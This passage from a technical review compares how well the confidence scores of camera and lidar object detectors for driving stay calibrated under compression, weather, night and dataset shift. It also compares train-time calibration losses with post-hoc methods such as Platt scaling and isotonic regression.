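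Some of these differences may come from how Hofstätter calculated uncertainty. YOLO11n gives each class a separate sigmoid score, but for the sampled methods Hofstätter applied a softmax to the logits and took the entropy. If a box has a logit of −2 for car and −12 for each of the other 79 classes, its sigmoid score for car is only 0.12, but the softmax gives car a probability above 0.99, so the entropy indicates near certainty. This happens because the softmax only compares the classes with one another and does not account for the possibility that the box contains no object. The low AUROC of the sampled methods is therefore weak evidence against sampling itself.

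The evidence output performs almost like the simplest method partly because it depends on the same class scores. It predicts one number E for each box and sets α_k = 1 + E·c_k, where c_k is the score for class k. With 80 classes and E = 100, a box whose only non-zero score is 0.9 has an uncertainty of 80/170 = 0.47, and a box whose only non-zero score is 0.3 has an uncertainty of 80/110 = 0.73. If E were the same for every box, the method would still rank these two by their class scores.

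Hofstätter describes the unmodified detector as well calibrated but measures only how well uncertainty ranks detections. Halving every confidence score would leave the detector's AUROC at 0.901 but greatly change its calibration error. The tests also used familiar classes in new conditions, and Hofstätter suggests epistemic estimates might help more with new kinds of object.

### Compression can change the scores

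Developers often fit a detector onto an embedded processor using quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits, or pruning, which removes weights that seem to matter little. A network with 3 million weights takes 12 megabytes at 32 bits per weight and 3 megabytes at 8 bits. Quantisation and pruning both slightly change the calculations in every layer, and an accuracy test can miss the effect on confidence.

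If quantisation raises every logit of a sigmoid detector by 0.5, a score of 0.50 becomes 0.62 and a score of 0.80 becomes 0.87, but the order of the boxes stays the same, so average precision does not change. Platt scaling can undo this shift because it adds an offset to the logit. Temperature scaling only divides the logit, so a logit that moved from −0.5 to 0 would stay at 0. In an evidential network that calculates evidence as the exponential of a logit, the same shift multiplies all the evidence by 1.65 and makes the network appear more certain.

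Real compression errors vary between images and may be larger for some classes or in low light. A developer should therefore fit any post-hoc correction to the compressed model and measure calibration on the version that runs in the vehicle. Hofstätter converted the models to another format for the CPU timings but measured accuracy and uncertainty only on the original GPU versions.

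## Benchmarks of camera detectors under corruption, weather and change of place

The best-known test of uncertainty under dataset shift concerns classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on clean images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on copies of the test images altered by 16 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They compared an ordinary network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several approximate Bayesian methods.

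At low severity, all the methods had similarly low expected calibration error (ECE). As severity rose, accuracy fell and ECE grew for every method. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images was still better than no correction, but its ECE rose steeply, and dropout and ensembles tended to do better. Ensembles had the lowest ECE under strong corruption. An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit, and a single network with twice as many filters gave none, so the ensemble's greater size does not explain its advantage. A network with dropout only before the last layer did worse on shifted images than the ordinary network, so detectors that apply dropout only in the head to save time may also do worse under shift.

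The ranking differed on some other data. On rotated and displaced handwritten digits, variational inference, which learns a distribution for the weights, performed best, but it was hard to train on larger datasets. On records of advertising clicks, the researchers randomized a growing share of the entries. Temperature scaling then gave a worse Brier score than no correction, and dropout overtook ensembles once more than 60% of the entries were random.

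Hekler and colleagues later found that corruption improved the calibration of some newer, underconfident classifiers, so it does not always make calibration worse. Their results still support the warning about corrections fitted on clean data.

### Two ways to build a shifted test set

Researchers can add artificial fog or blur to existing test images. The objects and labels stay the same, so any change in calibration error comes from the corruption, and testing at several severity levels shows how quickly the error grows. But artificial fog changes only the pixels, whereas real fog also means fewer pedestrians and more cars with their headlights on.

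The alternative is to test on a different dataset, where the differences are real but mixed together. Deshmukh and colleagues note that changes in appearance, class frequencies, scene layout and annotation can reinforce one another. For example, annotators of the driving dataset nuImages drew one box around a bicycle and its rider, while those of BDD100K drew a separate box for each. Suppose a bicycle is 60 pixels high, or 140 with its rider, and both boxes are equally wide. A detector trained on nuImages boxes the whole cyclist, which gives an IoU of 60/140, or 0.43, with the BDD100K bicycle box. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, this counts as a false positive unless the evaluators first merge the BDD100K boxes.

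### The self-aware detection benchmark

Oksuz and colleagues combined a change of dataset with image corruption in their benchmark. They trained detectors for everyday photographs on COCO and tested them on 45,000 images from Objects365. For driving, they trained on nuImages and tested on 45,000 images from BDD100K. They corrupted each of these test images at severities 1, 3 and 5, choosing one of 15 corruption types at random each time. Both test sets also include 110,000 images that contain none of the classes the detectors had learned, so each has 155,000 different images.

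They used validation images from the original source to set each detector's operating threshold and fit a linear correction to its scores. The table shows the results at that threshold, in percent. LRP is the localisation-recall-precision error, which includes missed objects, and LaECE is the calibration error that also accounts for box fit.

| Detector and use | LRP, original source | LRP, new source | LRP, new source, corrupted | LaECE, new source | LaECE, new source, corrupted |
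|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, general | 59.5 | 74.9 | 84.4 | 17.3 | 18.1 |
| Deformable DETR, general | 55.9 | 72.3 | 81.9 | 16.4 | 17.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, driving | 54.3 | 73.1 | 83.0 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| ATSS, driving | 53.2 | 71.5 | 81.5 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

The change of source raised LRP by 15 to 19 points, and corruption added about 10 more. Yet corruption barely changed LaECE in the general setting and lowered it in the driving setting. One reason is that LaECE covers only the boxes a detector reports. Another is that detectors could reject severity-5 images without penalty, so the corrupted results can leave out some of the hardest images.

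The linear correction still helped under shift. For Faster R-CNN in the general setting, it reduced LaECE from 41.7% to 17.2% on the new source and from 43.9% to 18.1% on the corrupted images. Even an imperfect correction was a large improvement because Faster R-CNN's original scores were so far from the LaECE target. This is consistent with the classifier study, where temperature scaling also helped on corrupted images but did not keep the error low.

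### Deciding whether to trust a whole image

The benchmark also tests whether a detector can reject images that contain nothing it has learned to detect. The best simple measure of an image's uncertainty was one minus the average score of its three most confident detections. If the three scores are 0.95, 0.92 and 0.89, the uncertainty is 0.08.

Oksuz and colleagues evaluated this measure with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. In the general setting, the AUROC was 99.4–99.8% for photographs of house numbers, 97.4–98.1% for wildlife, and 83.7–85.7% for Objects365 images of unfamiliar objects. The Objects365 images most resemble the familiar ones, which got the higher uncertainty in about one pair in six.

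The AUROC depends heavily on how the detections' uncertainties are combined. Adding up the uncertainties of all Faster R-CNN's detections gave an AUROC of 20.9%, far below the 50% expected by chance, because the sum also depends on how many boxes the detector returns. Predicted box variances gave AUROCs of about 85–88%, compared with 94% for class scores.

The driving detectors reached an AUROC of about 95% on the Objects365 images. But these images are not street scenes, so the test is easier than finding an unfamiliar object on an ordinary road. If a street contains three confidently detected cars and a fallen tree, the image's uncertainty is still 0.08. An empty road with top scores of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.06 has an uncertainty of 0.92, even though it contains nothing unfamiliar. The familiar test images all contain known objects, so this second mistake does not lower the AUROC. A high AUROC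 here mainly shows that detectors give low scores when no known object is present.

### Pretrained detectors on photographs from another source

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (Huseljic, Herde and colleagues, 2024) tested how well detectors trained on COCO perform on photographs from Open Images. It used two small sets of classes, one with giraffes and elephants and the other with ten kinds of road user and street object.

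Their preferred measure, the marginal calibration error (MCE), measures the calibration of the probabilities for every class, including "background". If a detector gives a box 0.6 for pedestrian and 0.4 for e-scooter rider, a planner may need both probabilities to be accurate. The MCE also counts a missed object as a prediction of background with probability 1, so misses raise it. Each cell gives the COCO result, then the Open Images result.

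| Classes and detector | mAP | MCE |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, DETR | 0.488, 0.381 | 0.059, 0.099 |
| Traffic, Faster R-CNN | 0.473, 0.387 | 0.085, 0.150 |
| Animals, DETR | 0.701, 0.718 | 0.053, 0.046 |
| Animals, Faster R-CNN | 0.639, 0.648 | 0.140, 0.112 |

Both accuracy and calibration got worse on the traffic images. For DETR, a precision-based version of the expected calibration error, which ignores misses, also rose from 0.044 to 0.073, so the reported boxes themselves were less well calibrated. On the animal images, both accuracy and calibration improved. The animals in Open Images were about 50% bigger and there were fewer in each picture, which made the task easier. It is therefore hard to predict how a change of source will affect the expected calibration error without knowing whether the new images are harder.

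Despite the shift in the traffic images, the entropy of the detectors' predictions had almost the same distribution on both sources, so a monitor that watched for rising entropy would have missed the loss of calibration. On images with only unknown classes, the detectors confidently predicted background. This is consistent with the high AUROCs in the self-aware benchmark, because a detector that finds nothing has no confident detections. The planner can therefore receive the same output for an unknown obstacle as for an empty road.

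Removing duplicate and low-scoring boxes changed Faster R-CNN's object scores on the animal images from underconfident to overconfident. For the traffic classes in COCO, the MCE rose from 0.030 to 0.085, though the two figures cover different sets of boxes and the first includes many that a planner would never receive. On the same images, a measure that checks only the highest class probability fell from 0.065 to 0.057. On the Open Images version, however, that measure rose from 0.056 to 0.135, so a check on familiar images could have missed the problem.

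Huseljic and colleagues traced part of the miscalibration to the way DETR's training loss weights the background class. They retrained the last layers 100 times with higher weights. On the animal images, the best weight was 8.6, compared with the default of 0.1. On the traffic images, raising the weight also improved calibration up to a point and then made it worse, so a developer needs separate calibration data to choose the weight. They did not test whether the improvement holds under dataset shift.

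### Real fog, rain, snow and night

Many weather benchmarks measure only accuracy, including those by Michaelis and colleagues (2019) on artificially corrupted images and by Bijelic and colleagues (2020) on real fog and snow. They can show that a detector finds fewer objects, but not whether its confidence scores remain reliable.

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured both. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from the ACDC dataset. The table compares clear days with night, the condition with the lowest accuracy. The ECE here compares each box's confidence with whether the box is correct.

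| Detector | mAP at IoU 0.5, clear | mAP at IoU 0.5, night | ECE, clear | ECE, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| YOLO11m | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.202 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.438 | 0.579 |

The YOLO detectors lost more than half their accuracy at night, while their ECE fell slightly. Faster R-CNN and DETR became worse calibrated in all four conditions. DETR was already inaccurate on clear days, perhaps because all the detectors used the same learning rate. Its result is therefore weak evidence about DETR's design in general. Each detector was also trained only once.

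The paper gives no score cutoff for its ECE calculation, so the low ECE of the YOLO detectors needs checking at the operating threshold. Large numbers of very low-scoring boxes can keep ECE low even when the scores a planner would use are miscalibrated.

The accuracy figures also depend on a few rare objects. The night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, but these two classes make up half of the mAP. YOLO11m's average precision fell by 54% across all four classes, but by only 27% for cars and people alone. In fog, its mAP did not fall, because a better score on just 23 buses offset a 10% drop for people. Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, found that a threshold set for mixed weather missed too many objects in the fog images of DAWN. "Fog" can mean anything from light haze to near-zero visibility, so a result for one fog dataset may not apply to another.

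Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses to environmental change alone, because the training set had no bad-weather images. But BDD100K and ACDC also differ in their locations and cameras. A clear-weather test on the same roads with the same camera would show how much of the loss came from the weather.

Dadboud and colleagues separated some of these factors in a drone-detection dataset that includes simulated weather. They trained Faster R-CNN on simulated winter images of drones against the sky. Its average precision was 67.1% against the sky but 0.2% against trees. In simulated fog, average precision rose to 98.7%, yet the uncertainty estimated with dropout also rose by about a quarter, in response to the unfamiliar appearance. Across the tested conditions, detection calibration error tended to rise with average precision.

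### When calibration stays flat because objects disappear

A detector can remain well calibrated in the dark by reporting only the objects that are still easy to see. The precision and recall figures from the ACDC study suggest that this happened with YOLOv8m. Out of every 100 pedestrians, it found 54 on clear days, with 19 false alarms, and 32 at night, with 9 false alarms. Its precision therefore rose from 74% to 78%, so a calibration measure based on reported boxes would not necessarily get worse.

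For every 100 pedestrians, Faster R-CNN missed 41 and produced 111 false alarms on clear days, and missed 61 and produced 85 false alarms at night. Unlike Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8m had more missed pedestrians than false alarms on the clear BDD100K images. Different operating thresholds probably account for part of this difference.

The LRP totals for the 45,000 BDD100K images in the self-aware benchmark combine misses, false alarms and imprecise boxes, so a developer cannot tell from them whether most errors are missed objects. An evaluator would have to count each kind of error at the chosen threshold to find out.

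Correcting a detector's scores cannot recover objects that it never proposed. Deshmukh and colleagues make this point by splitting detection into two stages, one that proposes regions and one that classifies them. If the proposals cover 95% of objects on clear days but only 60% in fog, the detector will miss at least 40% of objects in fog, however good its second stage is. They recommend measuring proposal recall, classification on true boxes, box error and calibration separately in the new conditions.

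In both the corruption and cross-dataset studies, accuracy usually falls when images become harder. Their calibration results differ partly because they use different measures. MCE, which counts missed objects, rose on the harder traffic images, while LaECE, which does not count them, stayed nearly flat under corruption. The results also depend on the detector. The ACDC study used one measure throughout and found opposite trends for YOLO and Faster R-CNN. A safety case therefore needs calibration results for the deployed detector at its operating threshold, and its miss rate in the same conditions.

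### How often the conditions occur

Neither corruption benchmarks nor natural datasets measure how often a vehicle will meet these conditions. In corruption benchmarks, researchers choose how many images to corrupt at each severity, and severity 3 does not correspond to a known visibility in metres. Natural datasets have a similar limit because their creators often seek out bad weather. The ACDC study used 1,661 rain images and 487 night images, but a car will not necessarily meet rain more than three times as often as darkness.

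YOLOv8m's miss rate is 46% on clear days and 68% at night. A vehicle that meets 10% of its pedestrians at night and the rest on clear days would therefore miss about 48% overall. If it met half of them at night, it would miss 57%. A developer needs records from the intended routes and hours to estimate the share met at night.

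## Comparisons of calibration by training and calibration afterwards

Developers can improve a detector's calibration during training or afterwards. Train-time methods add a term to the training loss that penalises badly calibrated confidence scores. Post-hoc methods, such as temperature scaling, use held-out data to correct the trained detector's scores.

Researchers who proposed train-time methods in 2022 and 2023 argued that post-hoc methods need held-out data that may not exist and work mainly on images like those used to fit them. In their experiments, train-time methods gave better calibration on familiar images and under shift. Kuzucu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2024 with more carefully fitted corrections. The post-hoc methods did much better on familiar images, but the results under shift depended on the kind of shift.

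### Four train-time methods

*Towards Improving Calibration in Object Detection Under Domain Shift* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a loss called TCD, which averages two penalties over each batch of training images. The first compares the mean confidence for each class with the share of image locations that belong to that class. If 2% of locations are on pedestrians and the mean pedestrian confidence is 0.05, this penalty is 0.03. It would be zero if every location had a pedestrian confidence of 0.02, so it cannot train the detector to identify which locations contain pedestrians. The second penalty is the average difference between confidence and IoU for regions matched to a real object. A box with a confidence of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.7 adds 0.2.

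Munir, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Precision and Confidence*, proposed BPC, which sorts detections by whether they are correct and whether their confidence is at least 0.5. The loss is

L = log(1 + (correct but unconfident + incorrect but confident) / (correct and confident + incorrect and unconfident))

If a batch has 10, 30, 40 and 20 detections in these groups, in the order of the formula, the loss is log(1 + 40/60) = 0.51. Counts have no useful gradient, so training uses smooth functions of the scores instead. Minimizing this smooth loss does not calibrate the scores of ambiguous boxes. If 70% of a group of indistinguishable boxes are real, the smooth loss is 0.17 when they all score 0.7 and zero when they all score 1. Any benefit for such boxes must therefore come from combining BPC with the detector's main loss.

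In *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection*, Pathiraja, Gunawardhana and Khan (2023) used Monte Carlo dropout during training. Their method, MCCL, converts the variance across passes into a certainty, 1 − tanh(variance), which is 1 when the variance is zero and approaches 0 as the variance grows. One penalty is the difference between a box's certainty and its IoU. Another averages each class's confidence and certainty, then compares the result with how often the class occurs.

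The box formula also counts the differences between the four box parameters as uncertainty. If every pass returns the same parameters (0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1), the certainty is only 0.89.

*Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) is for DETR-family detectors, which refine their predictions through a series of decoder layers. It measures how much each class logit varies between layers and multiplies the final logit by 1 − tanh(variance). With a variance of 0.5, a logit of 2 shrinks to 1.08, and its sigmoid score falls from 0.88 to 0.75. A logit of −2 also moves towards zero, so its score rises from 0.12 to 0.25. The network trains with these adjusted logits and can learn to compensate.

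The method also mixes each object's logits with the average logits of all objects in the image and softens the labels to match. With three objects of different classes and a mixing weight of 0.9, an object's label becomes 0.9 for its own class and 0.05 for each of the others.

The table shows the D-ECE, in percent, that the TCD and BPC papers report. The TCD results are for FCOS, a single-stage detector, and the BPC results are for Deformable DETR. The detectors were trained on COCO for the COCO tests and on Cityscapes for the rest.

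| Loss and test set | No calibration | Temperature scaling | Train-time loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCD, Cityscapes | 15.1 | 25.3 | 9.4 |
| TCD, Foggy Cityscapes | 18.4 | 22.7 | 5.5 |
| TCD, BDD100K | 19.5 | 27.4 | 12.4 |
| BPC, Cityscapes | 13.8 | 12.6 | 9.9 |
| BPC, Foggy Cityscapes | 19.5 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| BPC, BDD100K | 11.7 | 24.5 | 10.6 |
| BPC, COCO | 12.8 | 14.2 | 10.3 |
| BPC, corrupted COCO | 10.8 | 12.3 | 9.4 |

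Pathiraja and colleagues also report lower calibration error in and out of domain for FCOS and Deformable DETR. Munir and colleagues report that Cal-DETR was better calibrated than competing train-time methods in three in-domain and four out-of-domain settings, with equal or better accuracy.

Temperature scaling made calibration worse in six of the eight tests above. A temperature of 1 leaves every score unchanged, so a suitable fit should rarely do much worse than no correction. These results suggest a problem with how the researchers fitted the temperature.

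### Platt scaling and isotonic regression for detectors

Kuzucu and colleagues adapted two old post-hoc methods to detectors. Platt scaling converts a score p back to a logit, multiplies it by a, adds b, and applies the sigmoid again:

new score = σ(a · σ⁻¹(p) + b)

With a = 0.8 and b = −0.5, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.78 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.38. Temperature scaling has no offset b, so it cannot change a sigmoid score of 0.5.

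The parameters a and b are fitted by minimising the cross-entropy between the new score and the box's IoU, −[IoU · log(score) + (1 − IoU) · log(1 − score)]. For a single box, the cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the IoU.

Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing curve closest to the observed IoUs. Suppose five boxes, in order of increasing score, have IoUs of 0.1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The second and third are out of order, so the method replaces both with their mean, giving 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. These ties can slightly lower average precision.

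Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) warns that it is more prone to overfitting. In tests on classifiers, *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) found that Platt scaling lowered the log loss by 9.75% on average, while isotonic regression raised it slightly. This may be because isotonic regression assigns the top few predictions a probability of 1 if they are all correct in the calibration data, and a single later error at that score makes the log loss infinite. Fitting to IoU reduces this risk because even good boxes rarely have an IoU of 1.

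Detectors return many low-scoring boxes, which could dominate the fit of a calibration curve. Kuzucu and colleagues therefore choose a calibration threshold for each class, discard the boxes that score below it, and fit a separate curve to each class's remaining boxes. They then choose an operating threshold for the corrected scores. Both thresholds minimise the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP) on the held-out images.

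For example, suppose the calibration threshold for cars is 0.3 and the operating threshold is 0.35. A car scored 0.45 goes to the calibrator. If its corrected score is 0.38, the detector reports it. If a rare class has no boxes above its calibration threshold, no calibrator can be fitted for it and its scores stay unchanged.

### The re-evaluation on COCO

The table shows results for Deformable DETR on COCO, in percent, using boxes scored above 0.3. Each post-hoc method appears twice. One version is fitted to whether boxes were correct, which suits D-ECE, and the other is fitted for LaECE, which also accounts for how closely boxes fit the objects.

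| Method | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| TCD | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| BPC | 9.8 | 13.1 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9 | 16.3 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for D-ECE | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for LaECE | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for LaECE | 10.2 | 8.9 |

Cal-DETR reduced D-ECE by about a third, while Platt scaling nearly eliminated it. The gap of almost 8 points between them is too large to be due to chance in training. When Munir and colleagues trained with BPC from three random starting points, D-ECE ranged only from 8.6% to 9.1%, though on a different dataset.

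No method had the lowest error on both measures. Cal-DETR had a slightly higher average precision than the ordinary detector (44.4 compared with 44.1), a gain that post-hoc calibration cannot be expected to match. The comparison did not include MCCL.

### How earlier comparisons disadvantaged the simple methods

Earlier studies often fitted the post-hoc correction on the wrong dataset. Munir and colleagues, for instance, fitted temperature scaling on Objects365 for a detector trained and tested on COCO, and on BDD100K for one trained on Cityscapes. When Kuzucu and colleagues tested the same mismatch with isotonic regression, it raised D-ECE from 1.3% to 14.2%, which is worse than with no correction.

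Calibration afterwards can increase the error even when it is fitted on the right dataset. In the BPC experiments with Sim10K, a set of synthetic street images, D-ECE rose from 10.3% to 15.7% after a correction fitted on Sim10K's own validation images. The temperature fitted on BDD100K images also more than doubled the error on BDD100K itself.

The choice of boxes and the form of the correction also matter. Without calibration, Deformable DETR had a LaECE0 (the error relative to IoU) of 20.3% on Cityscapes. Kuzucu and colleagues found that ordinary temperature scaling gave 21.0% when fitted on BDD100K and 20.9% when fitted on Cityscapes, so fitting on the right dataset alone barely helped. Leaving out low-scoring boxes and fitting each class separately reduced the error to 12.7%. Adding the offset b, which turns temperature scaling into Platt scaling, reduced it to 9.6%, and isotonic regression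 gave 9.0%.

The fixed confidence threshold of 0.3 also favoured Cal-DETR, which had the lowest D-ECE at that threshold. Temperature scaling had a lower D-ECE than Cal-DETR at all the other thresholds shown, even when fitted on Objects365.

The baseline detectors were also undertrained. Earlier studies trained Deformable DETR for 50 passes through the data on both COCO and Cityscapes, although Cityscapes has about 40 times fewer images. This gave a D-ECE of 13.8% for the ordinary detector and 8.4% for Cal-DETR. When Kuzucu and colleagues used larger images and 200 passes, the ordinary detector reached 2.9% and Cal-DETR 4.0%. The ordinary detector's average precision also rose from 26.8 to 36.1. Cal-DETR's apparent advantage on Cityscapes therefore came largely from an undertrained baseline. The 1.1-point difference after the longer training is small and could be partly due to chance.

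Their other Cityscapes results are less conclusive about TCD, which had a D-ECE of 30.9% compared with 3.2% for the ordinary detector. No public version of TCD existed for Deformable DETR, so they wrote their own, and the poor result may be partly due to that implementation.

### Train-time work since the re-evaluation

Zhang and Su accept the main result and conclude that train-time calibration is worthwhile only if it corrects something that rescaling the scores cannot. Their example is the IoU test, which rejects many well-placed boxes around the tiny people in their drone images. A loss based on IoU lowers the confidence of these boxes.

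One study trained YOLOv8 with a loss simpler than the original BPC. This loss was the average difference between each box's confidence and its IoU. It increased the calibration error in all three groups of images, for example from 0.0689 to 0.0761 where people stood out least from the background. Replacing IoU with a similarity based on pixel distance reduced the calibration error measured against that similarity, with almost no change in accuracy. Applying isotonic regression after training reduced this error further, so the two approaches can be combined.

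The new loss mostly undoes the calibration error that the IoU loss adds. Zhang and Su also measured the average difference between confidence and correctness, using the distance measure to judge each detection as correct or incorrect. The difference was 0.105 with no calibration loss, 0.117 with the IoU loss and 0.109 with the distance loss. Isotonic regression applied to the IoU-trained detector gave 0.104. The differences among the lowest three values are within the variation between training runs.

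Changing the training images had a larger effect. Randomly altering the brightness and contrast of small blocks in each training image reduced the calibration error in the least clear group from 0.073 to 0.049 and changed average precision by less than half a point. Training can therefore affect calibration substantially without a special loss.

*Calibration in One Go* (2026) combines the two approaches for classifiers by treating post-hoc calibration as an optimisation problem nested inside network training. It works with ordinary training losses or with losses designed for calibration. Tests on detectors would need to compare it with a well-fitted post-hoc correction of an ordinary detector, because earlier calibration losses looked strong mainly against weak baselines.

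### The same corrections under shift

Kuzucu and colleagues also fitted their corrections on clean images from the original source and tested them on shifted images. Obj45K is the set of 45,000 Objects365 images from the self-aware benchmark. Results on the corrupted sets are averaged over 15 kinds of corruption at the three lowest severities, and Foggy Cityscapes adds artificial fog with visibility of 600, 300 or 150 metres. The table gives LaECE0 for Deformable DETR, in percent.

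| Test set | No calibration | Cal-DETR | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 12.7 | 11.6 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| Corrupted COCO | 14.6 | 13.8 | 12.8 | 10.7 |
| Obj45K | 16.4 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes | 20.3 | 21.3 | 9.6 | 9.0 |
| Corrupted Cityscapes | 21.4 | 23.0 | 17.7 | 16.4 |
| Foggy Cityscapes | 18.5 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 10.0 |

Isotonic regression fitted on clean images still improved calibration on corrupted and foggy images. On Obj45K, its effect depended on the measure. Calibration became slightly worse by one measure, but the average difference between each box's score and its own IoU (LaACE0) fell from 35.8% to 33.3%.

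Cal-DETR had a higher error than the uncalibrated detector on four of the six sets. This comparison favours the post-hoc methods because Kuzucu and colleagues fitted them to IoU, the target of LaECE0, while the train-time papers reported D-ECE. The comparison therefore does not disprove the earlier D-ECE results under shift, but it gives no sign that training makes calibration more robust.

A correction fitted on clean images can help under one shift and harm under another. Suppose a detector's scores are 0.12 too high on clean images, so the calibrator subtracts 0.12. If a shift makes the uncorrected scores 0.20 too high, the correction reduces the error to 0.08. If the shift instead leaves them only 0.04 too high, the corrected scores are 0.08 too low, which is worse. A fixed subtraction helps only if the new error is in the same direction as the old one and more than half its size.

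This also fits the self-aware benchmark, where a correction greatly improved the calibration of Faster R-CNN on the same Objects365 images. Its original scores were much worse calibrated than Deformable DETR's, so correction could improve them more.

Detection itself was much worse in fog. With isotonic regression, LRP error rose from 56.8% on clear Cityscapes images to 69.5% in fog. Because the fog is artificial, this test is easier for a calibrator than real fog in another city.

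A developer cannot tell from clean images how a correction will affect calibration in new conditions, but a small labelled set from those conditions could show it. The Cityscapes calibrators used only 250 images, with about 5,200 labelled objects. Without such a set, developers can distort the clean calibration images before fitting, a method that Munir and colleagues attribute to Tomani and colleagues (2021). The resulting correction is a compromise between clean and distorted conditions. If boxes scored 0.8 are right 75% of the time on clean images and 45% on distorted ones, an equal mixture of the two gives a corrected score of 0.6, which is too low in clear weather and too high in bad weather.

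### When confident errors become training labels

Domain adaptation retrains a detector for new conditions, often with unlabelled images. In self-training, the detector labels these images itself. For example, a detector trained in clear weather processes foggy images, and the developer treats its most confident detections as correct labels for further training. If 60% of those detections are correct, 40% of the new labels are wrong. Deshmukh and colleagues describe the resulting confirmation bias, in which retraining reinforces the errors and produces even noisier labels in the next round.

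Munir and colleagues note that these labels usually give the class a probability of 1, even when the detector was uncertain. They run Monte Carlo dropout on each image, group boxes of the same class that overlap by more than 0.5 IoU, and calculate an uncertainty u for each group. Highly confident detections get a target of 1 − u instead of 1. For less confident ones, the target is the mean confidence multiplied by 1 − u, so a detection with a mean confidence of 0.6 and u = 0.1 gets a target of 0.54.

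The table shows their results for detectors based on FCOS, trained on Cityscapes and tested on Foggy Cityscapes, in percent.

| Training | D-ECE | Average precision at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.4 | 20.4 |
| No adaptation, with TCD | 5.5 | 22.4 |
| Self-training | 22.1 | 35.0 |
| Self-training, softened labels | 19.5 | 34.2 |
| Self-training, with TCD | 19.1 | 35.2 |
| Self-training, softened labels and TCD | 16.7 | 36.9 |

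Self-training greatly improved accuracy but raised the calibration error. Softened labels and TCD together brought the error below its original level, but the unadapted detector with TCD had only a third of that error, despite being much less accurate. A developer who chose by D-ECE alone would therefore pick a worse detector. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

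### Recalibrating without labels from the new conditions

After adaptation, the detector's confidence scores still need correcting for the new conditions, but there are no labels for those conditions. A common approach is importance weighting, as in conformal prediction, with weights from a second classifier trained to distinguish old images from new ones. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that the calibration still uses only old images. Accuracy usually remains higher on old images even after adaptation, so the corrected scores can still be too confident on new ones.

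*Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Using Estimated Accuracy* (Penso and Goldberger, 2024) instead estimates the network's accuracy on the new images. The method adjusts the network's accuracy on the labelled source data for the new domain, then corrects the confidence scores to match this estimate. For example, if the mean confidence on the new images is 0.85 but the estimated accuracy is 70%, the correction should lower the mean confidence to about 0.70. The method did significantly better than importance weighting on several standard datasets.

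The result depends on the estimate. If the true accuracy is 60%, scores with a mean of 0.70 are still 10 points too high on average. Matching the overall mean also does not guarantee that boxes scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

These methods are for classifiers, which give one answer per image. A detector would need an estimate of precision, which changes with the operating threshold. Choosing that threshold by LRP requires labels because LRP counts missed objects.

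## Evidence from lidar and multi-camera 3D detection

A planner needs an object's position in metres, which a box on a camera image does not show directly. 3D detectors estimate this position from several cameras or from a lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their echoes to build a cloud of points. A 3D box has a position, a size and a heading (the direction the object faces). A detector can predict a variance for each of these as well as a confidence score for the box.

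Lidar measures distance accurately, but the number of points on an object falls roughly with the square of its distance. A car that returns 800 points at 10 metres returns about 50 at 40 metres. Other objects can hide part of the car, and rain or snow scatters some pulses before they reach it. The detector then has less evidence, so its uncertainty should rise.

### Matching boxes and describing a heading

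In 3D, as in drone images of tiny people, the same position error lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. Seen from above, a sideways error of 0.3 metres leaves an IoU of 0.33 for a pedestrian's box 0.6 metres wide, but 0.73 for a car's box 1.9 metres wide. The driving dataset nuScenes therefore counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre. This rule treats the two errors the same, but it ignores size and heading, so a car's box turned by 90 degrees can still count as correct.

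Headings need their own distribution because angles wrap around. Headings of 359 and 1 degrees differ by only 2 degrees, but a normal distribution would treat the difference as 358. Zhong, Zhu and Peng (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Voxel based 3D Object Detection and Tracking with von-Mises Loss*, used the von Mises distribution, which resembles a normal distribution wrapped around a circle. For a predicted heading θ and a true heading θ_t, the training loss is

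L = log I₀(κ) − κ cos(θ − θ_t)

where κ measures concentration, much like 1/σ², and I₀ is a Bessel function that makes the probabilities total 1. If the heading is off by 10 degrees, the loss is lowest at a κ of about 33, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 10 degrees. If it is off by more than 90 degrees, the loss is lowest at κ = 0, where all headings are equally likely. Training would then push the variance up without limit, so Zhong and colleagues added a penalty on large variances.

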